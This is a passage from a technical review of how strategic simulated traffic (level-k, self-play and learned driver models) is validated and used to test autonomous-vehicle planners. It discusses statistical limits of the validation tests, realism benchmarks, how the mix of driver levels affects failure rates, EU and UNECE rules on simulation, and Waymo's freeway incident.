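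A success means only that the test did not reject the policy, as Albaba and Yildiz acknowledge. With three visits, the test can reject few policies. If a driver took the same action all three times, the test cannot reject any policy that gives this action a probability of at least 37%, because 0.37³ is just over 5%. With five visits, the minimum is 55%.

The test result also depends on the order in which the seven actions are listed. If a driver takes the same action three times out of three, the test rejects the uniform policy when that action is among the first two or last two on the list, but not when it is one of the middle three. Braking and accelerating have a natural order, but lane changes have no obvious place in it.

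Raising the minimum from three visits to five makes the test stricter, and every success rate fell. The uniform policy's rate fell proportionally much more, by more than half on I-80, while the rate for level-k drivers with exact observations fell by a tenth. This is good evidence that the trained policies partly capture how people drive. But if they matched human driving exactly, the test would reject them in no more than about 5% of situations. It rejected them in 23–36%, even with so little data.

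The policies also differed considerably from real drivers in the situations that passed. With exact observations and at least three visits, the average error in these situations was 0.71 on US-101 and 0.62 on I-80. These figures are apparently sums over the seven actions, with a maximum of 2. Albaba and Yildiz define the error as a mean over the actions, but such a mean could never exceed 0.29. If the figures are sums, a policy with an error of 0.71 would have to shift about 36% of its probability to other actions to match the driver. Some of the error is sampling noise. A person who chose between two actions with probabilities of 60% and 40% would show an average error of 0.46 over three visits, even when compared with those same probabilities.

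A uniform policy is also a weak baseline, since it brakes hard as often as it holds its speed and changes lanes in two of every seven decisions. Albaba and Yildiz explain that any baseline must give probabilities over the same seven actions, which rules out many other driver models. Two better baselines would meet this condition. One would use the overall frequency of each action on that road, whatever the situation. The other is their own level-0 rule, with small probabilities in place of its zeros. If the level-0 rule matched people as well as the level-k drivers do, reasoning about others would not explain the level-k drivers' success.

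The results provide little evidence about the right mix of levels. Albaba and Yildiz report a single success rate for all the level-k policies, and they don't specify which level supplies the prediction for a given driver. If a situation counted as a success whenever any of the three levels passed, the level-k model had three chances to pass while the uniform policy had only one. Separate results for each level would remove this doubt and might show whether most drivers really are level 1.

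An earlier study, *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data* (Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues, 2019), used the same test and the US-101 recording, but its drivers observed only five other cars. The level-k drivers did much better than the uniform policy, but the uniform policy still passed in a reasonable share of situations. Albaba and colleagues explain that most situations had too few visits for the test to reject even a policy with no preferences. They plot the results for each driver and give no average.

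Both studies exclude situations that a driver met fewer than three times. The statistics require this, but it removes most of the situations that matter for safety. On a short stretch of highway, a driver may follow the car ahead in much the same way dozens of times, but is unlikely to have three similar near-misses. The comparison therefore covers mainly routine driving, while strategic traffic is valuable for its rare conflicts over a gap.

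### A crash rate that the simulations cannot confirm

Albaba and Yildiz also describe their drivers' crash rates as realistic, citing a US average of two crashes per million miles. They ran 100 simulations of 100 seconds for each level and each number of cars. No car could exceed 24.59 m/s (55 mph), so the evaluated driver covered at most

$$100\times100\times24.59\text{ m}\approx 246\text{ km},$$

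or about 153 miles, in each set of runs. A single crash in that distance would already be more than 3,000 times the national rate.

If the driver covered 153 miles without a crash, the 3/n rule would show only that its crash rate is below about 20,000 per million miles. Pooling all three levels and all 11 traffic sizes would give at most 5,000 miles, and no crashes over that distance would lower the limit to about 600 per million. To show that the rate is no higher than two per million, the driver would need 1.5 million miles without a crash, or nearly a million runs at top speed.

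The runs can still show that these drivers crash less often than those in earlier simulators, because the earlier rates were so high. But they provide far too little evidence to claim that the crash rate is realistic, and that claim applies only to the single-level traffic in which each driver trained.

### Matching people by adjusting their caution

A model can also appear to fit because it accepts a range of actions. Sarkar and colleagues used recordings of intersections to test their level-1 model and two models based on a Nash equilibrium. In one of the equilibrium models, a driver accepts any action that is close to the equilibrium and safe enough by the driver's own standard. This model matched 53–90% of the decisions, compared with 51–65% for level 1.

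However, the model matched this many decisions only when its simulated drivers cared very little about safety. Each driver has a required level of safety between −1 and 1, and the model fitted people best with averages of −0.84 to −0.94. For the level-1 model, the averages were −0.4 to 0.51. Sarkar and colleagues consider these values more believable, so they prefer the level-1 model despite its lower match rate.

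The other equilibrium model accepts any action of the same type as the best one (waiting or going) that is better than every action of the opposite type. It matched only 22–45% of decisions. Even when two models start from the same equilibrium, their results can depend heavily on how the researcher allows for imperfect choices.

A fairer test would estimate each driver's level of caution from the first part of an encounter and then predict the rest. Sarkar and colleagues divide each six-second encounter into two-second steps, so their recordings should allow this. A model that fits the first step only with an implausible level of caution would probably predict the later steps badly.

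### Realism scores for whole scenes

Newer studies measure the realism of all the traffic in a scene, rather than one decision at a time. A common measure comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for traffic models. Each model simulates several possible continuations of a recorded scene. It scores well if the speeds, gaps and positions in the recording are likely given the range of values in those simulations.

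Distelzweig and colleagues applied this measure to the traffic in BehaviorBench. The table shows the results for the interactive scenes. The motion score covers quantities such as speed and acceleration, the interaction score covers collisions and distances between vehicles, and the road score covers how vehicles follow the road.

| Traffic | Strategic | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
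| Recorded | – | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART | no | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Self-play, normal style | yes | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| IDM | no | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Self-play, aggressive style | yes | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Self-play, cautious style | yes | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Plain self-play | yes | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random | no | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

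Recorded traffic scores only 0.80, so that is the practical maximum. SMART's score is 85% of the way from the score for random motion to the score for recorded traffic, compared with 67% for IDM and 59% for plain self-play. The overall scores in the randomly chosen scenes were the same for all four.

Plain self-play drivers learned entirely by interacting with other vehicles, but even their interaction score was lower than that of IDM cars, which ignore the next lane. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the low scores to the simple reward, which does not discourage sudden braking or swerving. The drivers with a richer reward scored about the same as the IDM cars.

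Being strategic and being human-like are therefore separate properties. How closely a driver resembles people also depends on its reward, its view of the road and its mistakes. SMART is more human-like than any strategic driver in the table, although it has no goals of its own.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Plain self-play vehicles had a lower realism score than IDM vehicles but were closer to the recorded positions, at an average distance of 6.5 metres compared with 7.4. Of the three driving styles, the aggressive drivers were closest, which Distelzweig and colleagues link to a target speed near the average in the recordings. A better choice of speed can therefore make traffic look more human without changing how drivers respond to each other.

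These scores average over many ordinary moments, so they might miss a strategic driver's advantage when cars compete for one gap. Applying the same measure to level-k traffic with highway recordings would allow a direct comparison with SMART and IDM.

For nuPlan-R, Peng and colleagues compared the times to collision in simulated and recorded traffic, using a divergence that is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.0149 for nuPlan-R's learned traffic and 0.0615 for IDM. On a measure of how varied the vehicles' paths were, recorded traffic scored 0.988, nuPlan-R 0.987 and IDM 0.841.

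Some of this similarity arises because many nuPlan-R vehicles simply replay the recording. But Nexus, the model Peng and colleagues based theirs on, scored almost as well, with a divergence of 0.018 and a diversity of 0.975. Nexus doesn't seem to mix reacting and replayed vehicles, so replay probably explains only a small part of the improvement over IDM.

IDM vehicles drove more carefully than people in some respects. They never left the drivable area, while the replayed vehicles did so in 4.4% of cases and the nuPlan-R vehicles in 4.8%. They also collided with one another less often than vehicles in the other two kinds of traffic. A traffic model can therefore be less realistic because its vehicles drive too carefully. However, IDM vehicles and the test vehicle collided in 2.3% of cases, compared with 1.5% in nuPlan-R. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the IDM's late reactions.

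### When the test vehicle leaves the recording

A perfect copy of a recording would get the best realism score, but it would be useless once the test vehicle deviated from the recording. In the usual realism test, the traffic model also drives the test vehicle, so it can coordinate all the vehicles and make its own predictions about the test vehicle correct. In a real test, a separate planner chooses the test vehicle's actions.

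In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test for this situation. They used a learned planner to generate new paths for the test vehicle in nuPlan scenes, kept the paths that were physically possible and that put pressure on other vehicles, and then checked these by hand. Of the 2,636 final scenes, 937 change the test vehicle's speed, 900 move it sideways, for example into another lane, and 799 send it in a different direction. The surrounding vehicles receive no warning and have eight seconds of simulated time to respond.

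When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one hit the test vehicle in 83% of scenes, with an average of 0.983 collisions per scene. When SMART, a learned traffic model, controlled the surrounding vehicles instead, they caused an average of 0.142 collisions with the test vehicle per scene, or about one in every seven scenes. The average was only 0.0125, or about one in every 80 scenes, when SMART controlled the test vehicle as well.

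This elevenfold rise reflects harder scenes as well as poor reactions. Zhang and colleagues chose the test vehicle's new paths to create conflicts, whereas SMART would normally keep the vehicle close to its recorded path, so the scenes became harder at the same time as SMART lost control of the vehicle. Human drivers might also have crashed in some of these scenes, but the benchmark has no human results for comparison.

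The results show that realism scores are a poor guide to how well simulated drivers react to other vehicles. MTR, an older prediction model, strayed an average of 2.5 metres from the recorded paths, compared with 0.8 metres for SMART. Yet MTR caused 0.146 collisions per scene with an independent test vehicle, hardly more than SMART. It had more near-misses, with 0.58 vehicles per scene coming dangerously close to the test vehicle, compared with 0.40 for SMART. CATK, a version of SMART with further training, matched the recordings slightly better than SMART but reacted slightly worse.

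Most models had fewer collisions when they updated their plans more than once a second, because they could respond sooner to what the test vehicle had actually done. But very frequent updates could make some models perform worse by letting small errors build up.

ReactSim-Bench measures whether simulated drivers' responses are safe and physically possible, but not whether they resemble human responses. None of its measures rewards progress, so a vehicle that stopped at the first sign of trouble could score well, even though it would make room for a bad planner every time. A fuller test would also compare how often simulated drivers and people yield, hold their speed or close the gap.

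In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) tested a different model with an independent planner. AutoWorld learns from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It predicts which parts of the scene will be occupied, then generates motion that fits this prediction. The raw measurements can show causes of behaviour that are missing from a list of vehicle positions, such as a blind junction that makes a driver slow down. In scenes where many road users were hidden from the recording car, AutoWorld had a collision rate of 15%, compared with 58% for a similar model that learned only from vehicle paths.

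AutoWorld could simulate traffic around a test vehicle that it did not control, but the traffic became noticeably less plausible. When AutoWorld drove every vehicle, its collision rate was 8.1%. When a separate planner drove the test vehicle, that vehicle and the traffic collided at a rate of 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. The share of time that vehicles spent off the road more than doubled, from 5.9% to about 13%. Nexus did far worse, with collision rates of 34.5% and 38.3% in the same two tests.

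These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who found that Nexus vehicles and the test vehicle collided in only 1.75% of cases. The two studies used different planners, and perhaps different scenes and ways of counting collisions. Until researchers agree on these details, a low collision rate in one paper is weak evidence of how the same traffic would behave in another. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also don't report who was at fault. If the traffic causes collisions in even a few percent of scenes, those collisions can hide real differences between two good planners.

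### Putting a person in the traffic

Recordings cannot show how people would have responded to a path that the test vehicle never took. One way to find out is to let a person drive one of the surrounding vehicles. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) presents a simple simulator for this purpose. The person drives with either a keyboard or a steering wheel and pedals while a planner controls the test vehicle, and the two respond to each other in real time.

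If a planner takes too long to compute a path, the picture freezes or lags, and the person's reactions appear slower than they are. Bi and Wang therefore run the planner separately from the rest of the simulation and skip drawing some frames when the program falls behind. At the end of one test, simulated time differed from real time by 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 402 milliseconds without these measures.

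In Bi and Wang's demonstration, a human-driven car cuts in front of the test vehicle and stops. A planner based on the IDM brakes to a halt behind it, while a second planner, which predicts the car's motion a short way ahead, changes lanes. This shows that a person can create a conflict that two planners resolve differently. It provides no evidence yet about typical human behaviour, because the researchers did not recruit a group of participants or compare anyone's driving with real traffic.

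The same set-up could supply the human results that ReactSim-Bench lacks. In the merging scene, for example, many participants could each drive the follower while the test vehicle signals, hesitates or moves over early. Researchers could compare the share of participants who yield with the shares among level-k drivers, self-play drivers and SMART vehicles in the same position. Some participants should meet the same test vehicle repeatedly, because people may learn that it always gives way and start to take advantage of it, which cannot appear in recordings made before such vehicles were common.

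People may take more risks in a simulator, where a crash has no consequences for them, and steering with a keyboard is less precise than steering a car. Participants would need to drive ordinary highway scenes first, so that researchers could compare their speeds and following gaps with recordings of real traffic before relying on how they respond to a new test vehicle.

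## What a test in strategic traffic can establish about safety

No existing traffic model reproduces human driving exactly, but how much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A developer may want to find situations that a policy handles badly, choose between two policies, or estimate how often a policy would fail on a real road. Finding failures requires the least realism in the background traffic, and estimating the failure rate requires the most.

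### Three uses of a simulator

To find a failure, a tester needs only one run in which a simulated car does something a real driver might do and the policy responds badly. It doesn't matter if simulated cars do this a hundred times too often, and frequent conflicts save computing time. Traffic that causes a safe-zone violation every nine minutes is useless for predicting crashes, but it can show that a planner ignores cars two lanes away. A series of successful runs is much weaker evidence, because the traffic may never have created the situation in which the policy fails.

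A fair comparison of two driving policies needs simulated traffic whose errors don't favour either one. If all the simulated drivers brake a little late, both policies may fail more often but keep the same ranking. If the drivers always give way to a car that pushes in, the more aggressive policy gains an advantage it wouldn't have on the road. Starting both policies from the same positions reduces the effect of chance but not this bias. Li and colleagues proposed their simulator as a complement to road tests, mainly for comparing policies and finding good initial settings beforehand.

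To estimate a real failure rate, simulated drivers must respond to the test vehicle as real drivers would, and with the same frequencies, even if it behaves unlike any vehicle in the recordings. Rahmani and colleagues call realism in response to such unfamiliar behavior "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys had not fully addressed. The simulation must also produce the right number of conflicts per mile, which depends partly on the test vehicle. For example, a policy that changes lanes half as often may have half as many chances to fail.

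### How the level mix changes the answer

Suppose a tester measures how often a policy fails in single encounters with drivers of each level. If p_k is the share of encounters that involve a level-k driver and r_k is the failure rate against that level, the overall rate is

$$R=\sum_k p_k\,r_k.$$

The table applies this to two invented policies and three mixes of driver levels, including the 28/41/31 split that a level-3 driver expects in the cognitive hierarchy model.

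| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | 10/60/30 mix | 28/41/31 mix | 50/30/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 8% | 1% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| B | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

Policy B is clearly better in the 10/60/30 mix, policy A is better in the 50/30/20 mix, and in between they almost tie. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that A has the lower rate whenever

$$4p_1<3p_0+2p_2.$$

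A is better if level-1 drivers account for less than a third of encounters, and B is better if they account for more than 43%. Between those limits, which is better depends on how the remaining encounters divide between levels 0 and 2.

More runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of mix. After 10,000 encounters in the 10/60/30 mix, a tester would know A's rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, but switching to the 50/30/20 mix changes that rate by 2.5 points. Since nobody has measured the mix on real highways, the small margin of error would make the result look more precise than it is.

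Publishing the failure rate for each level is more informative. In any mix of these three levels, B's overall rate would be between 3% and 4%, while A's could be between 0% and 8%. If one policy failed less often than the other against every level, it would also fail less often in single encounters under any mix.

The shares in the formula are shares of encounters, which can differ from shares of cars. Level-1 drivers change lanes often, so they may get into disproportionately many conflicts. If each level-1 driver has twice as many encounters with the test vehicle as other drivers do, a road with the 10/60/30 mix produces encounters in the proportions 6/75/19. A's failure rate then rises from 5.1% to 6.2%, although the mix of cars on the road is the same.

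### When several neighbours interact

The sum works only if each encounter involves one other driver. In dense traffic, a failure may require a particular combination of neighbours. Suppose a policy never fails against a single driver but fails 10% of the time when it has a level-1 driver on each side, because both head for the gap it is moving into. Tests with one other driver give a failure rate of zero, so the sum is zero for every mix of drivers. If 60% of drivers are level 1 and the two neighbours' levels are independent, both neighbours are level 1 in 36% of cases and the true failure rate is 3.6%. Halving the level-1 share to 30% cuts the failure rate to a quarter of that, or 0.9%.

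For two neighbours, the tester therefore needs a failure rate for every pair of levels:

$$R=\sum_{j,k}p_j\,p_k\,r_{jk}.$$

Five neighbours in different positions, each at one of three levels, can form 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Running the whole mix is easier than testing each combination, but the result applies only to that mix.

Distelzweig and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much such combinations matter. They tested five planners among aggressive, normal and cautious self-play drivers separately, and then in traffic that mixed all three. If combining the styles made no difference, a planner's score in the mixed traffic would be close to the average of its three separate scores. The score was lower than the average in nine of the ten comparisons, but never by more than about two points out of 100, so the average would have been a good approximation in these scenes.

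It may work less well on a crowded highway with level-k drivers, because they meet some levels for the first time in the test. Drivers of the three styles already have experience of one another, since they all come from a single network that trained with all three.

### Judging a simulated collision

Before treating a collision in the simulator as a fault in the policy, the tester has to work out who caused it, whether a better policy could have avoided it, and whether it happens in other kinds of traffic.

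BehaviorBench separately measures collisions that the planner caused, but any collision ends the run before the planner reaches its destination, so the score is zero whoever was at fault. Li and colleagues counted every entry into the safe zone. Counting only at-fault collisions can hide a policy that brakes so abruptly that other cars keep running into it, while counting all collisions penalises a policy for other drivers' mistakes. Testers can report both figures, but they also need a sensible rule for assigning blame. Blaming the rear car, as PHASE does in training, would excuse a test vehicle that cuts in too closely.

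Whether a collision was avoidable is partly a matter of physics. Suppose another car cuts in at distance d ahead of the test vehicle and then holds its speed. The test vehicle is closing in at Δv, reacts after t seconds and brakes at b. It can avoid a collision by braking if

$$d>\Delta v\,t+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}.$$

With a closing speed of 7 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the test vehicle needs a gap of 11.1 metres to avoid a collision. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds, it needs 6.2 metres. After a cut-in at 8 metres, a collision is therefore unavoidable for a driver with the slower reaction but avoidable for a vehicle with the faster one. The tester must decide which reaction time to use as the standard.

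Whether a violation was avoidable also depends on how far back the tester rewinds the simulation. In the hidden-car conflict, nothing could prevent the violation once both cars had pulled out, because the simulator doesn't let drivers abandon a lane change. A moment earlier, the test vehicle could have stayed in its lane. A tester who knows what happened next can nearly always find an action that would have prevented the violation, so it is fairer to ask whether a policy with only the test vehicle's observations could have avoided the collision without being too cautious to be useful in similar situations.

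EU law also separates avoidable from unavoidable collisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires tests with both cut-ins where a vehicle can avoid a collision and cut-ins where it cannot.

The tester can check whether a failure recurs by restarting the run a few seconds before the collision and letting a different traffic model control the surrounding cars. A policy that collides with level-k drivers, MOBIL cars and SMART vehicles from the same starting point very probably has a weakness of its own. If it collides only with level-k drivers, they may be doing something that people never do, or they may be the only model in the test that reproduces a real kind of conflict. Putting people in the same situation in a driving simulator could help show which is the case.

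Agreement between driver models is weaker evidence if the models share a fault. Level-k and IDM drivers, for example, both register the car ahead at every time step, so neither will cause a crash by looking away from the road.

### A test that varies the traffic

A good test would change the type of traffic, the level mix and the density separately, and would keep some traffic models away from the developers until the end. One possible design is:

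| Background traffic | Training and tuning | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| IDM cars with MOBIL lane changes | yes | yes |
| Self-play drivers from one training run | yes | yes |
| Self-play drivers from other training runs | no | yes |
| Level-k drivers, each level alone and in three mixes | no | yes |
| Drivers that learned from recordings | no | yes |

The level-k row contains six kinds of traffic, so the final test has ten kinds in total. Testing each at three densities gives 30 conditions. With 10,000 runs of 200 seconds per condition, each policy would drive for almost two years of simulated time. At the speed of GigaFlow's simulator, this would take about an hour even with 20 background cars in every run, although large imitation models would be much slower.

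With only 1,000 runs per condition, a 5% failure rate would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. That is nearly as large as the difference between policies A and B in the 10/60/30 mix.

The tester should publish the result for each condition, because an average over all 30 would depend on how many conditions of each type the design happened to include. The tester should also report how often the vehicle completed its lane changes, because otherwise a policy that never leaves its lane would score best.

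Holding some driver models out of training guards against policies that have merely adapted to their training traffic, but only until developers act on the test results. If they change the policy after seeing how it performed among held-out level-k drivers, those drivers have become part of the tuning, so the next final test needs new ones, perhaps from another training run with a different level-0 rule.

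BehaviorBench reports a fairly stable ranking. The hybrid planner, which combines rules with a self-play policy, came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of traffic and scene type. The exception was in interactive scenes where the traffic consisted of copies of the self-play planner. There, the self-play planner beat the hybrid by 0.2 points. These results are good evidence that the hybrid's lead doesn't depend on one traffic model, but weaker evidence that the hybrid is safer, because when it falls back on the self-play policy, it chooses among actions using the benchmark's own scoring formula. This gives it an advantage over planners that optimize something else.

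### What regulators ask of simulated traffic

New international rules for automated vehicles allow simulation to count as evidence. A United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object to what will become Regulation No. 185, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States takes part through a parallel agreement, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement must still bring the rules into its national law.

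The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it depends more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

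*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by the testing-software company Foretellix, quotes the regulation's paragraphs on coverage. Virtual, track and road tests must together cover a reasonable range of the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and the manufacturer must explain how it measures this. The paragraphs address which situations the vehicle meets and which skills it demonstrates, but not how a simulated driver should make decisions. A manufacturer could test "merging into dense traffic" with IDM followers or with level-k followers and count the situation as covered either way, although the failure rates might be very different.

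An annex to the regulation lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a list helps testers choose situations, but a simulation must also determine when a road user behaves that way and what it is responding to. A guidance document that covers test environments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November 2026 session, may provide more detail.

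The EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles for certain uses covers simulation in much more detail. Its definition of closed-loop testing gives interaction with a traffic model as an example. But the rules on validating a simulator mention "road user interaction" only once, as an example of something a manufacturer may validate separately. The regulation doesn't require simulated drivers to be strategic or set a standard for how closely they must resemble people.

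Several general requirements could still apply to background traffic:

- The manufacturer must identify the settings that most affect the results. In the example with policies A and B, the level mix would be one of them.
- If the manufacturer can't determine a critical setting exactly, it must describe the uncertainty with a distribution or a confidence interval. A single mix, such as 10/60/30, would not be enough.
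- It must estimate the uncertainty that comes from its modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different modelling approaches where possible. Running the same policy in IDM, level-k and learned traffic would be such a comparison.
- It must be able to repeat a random run exactly, which makes it possible to rewind a collision and examine it.

The regulation also distinguishes randomness that a tester can only measure from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Variation between two runs with the same mix is randomness of this kind, while not knowing the real mix is missing knowledge. The manufacturer must add safety margins depending on how uncertain the results are.

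It is unclear whether an approval authority would insist on all this for simulated drivers. In its 2024 guidance on the regulation, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) advises that validation alone cannot make a simulator trustworthy, partly because real-world data are hard to obtain. It also considers it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator. This is reasonable for a general rule, but it leaves the manufacturer to propose how closely its simulated traffic must match human driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the part on virtual testing.

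The EU rules require a test of the conflict in the two-car game. An automated vehicle that can change lanes must react safely when another vehicle starts moving into the same space. If the other vehicle follows a script, the test shows whether the automated vehicle detects the conflict and backs off, but not what happens when the other driver is also deciding whether to back off.

The vehicle must meet a more demanding standard than any of these tests sets. The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Showing that a vehicle meets this standard requires comparing real-world rates, and current strategic traffic is less suited to that than to any other use of a simulator.

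### Waymo's road record and the closed freeway

Waymo publishes tools for simulating other road users, including the Waymax simulator and the Open Sim Agents Challenge. Distelzweig and colleagues note that SMART won the challenge in 2024. However, its collisions in ReactSim-Bench suggest that a winning model may still react badly to an unfamiliar planner. The public tools don't show which traffic Waymo uses to test its own cars.

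The company's road record provides a different kind of evidence. Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports the 82% reduction in injury crashes and also covers a failure on the freeway. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept operating on city streets.

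Strategic traffic alone would not have exposed this failure. The highway in Li and colleagues' simulator has three open lanes and no cones, signs or police. Their reward could even encourage the same mistake. A level-k driver would treat a patrol car holding back traffic as a slow car with an empty road ahead, and overtaking a slow car usually increases the reward. A tester would have to add closures and police instructions to the simulation and penalise the test vehicle for ignoring them. Regulators already know about this kind of situation, as the EU's list of tests includes temporary road works with signs and cones.

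Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because there was no crash. A car can drive smoothly into a closed road without adding to the count of injuries on real roads or the count of safe-zone violations in a simulator.

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how its cars handle conflicts over a gap in dense freeway traffic. Its driverless freeway rides can't provide new evidence while they are suspended. Simulation and test tracks can provide some evidence in the meantime, but the 82% reduction can't be used to check a simulator's freeway results.
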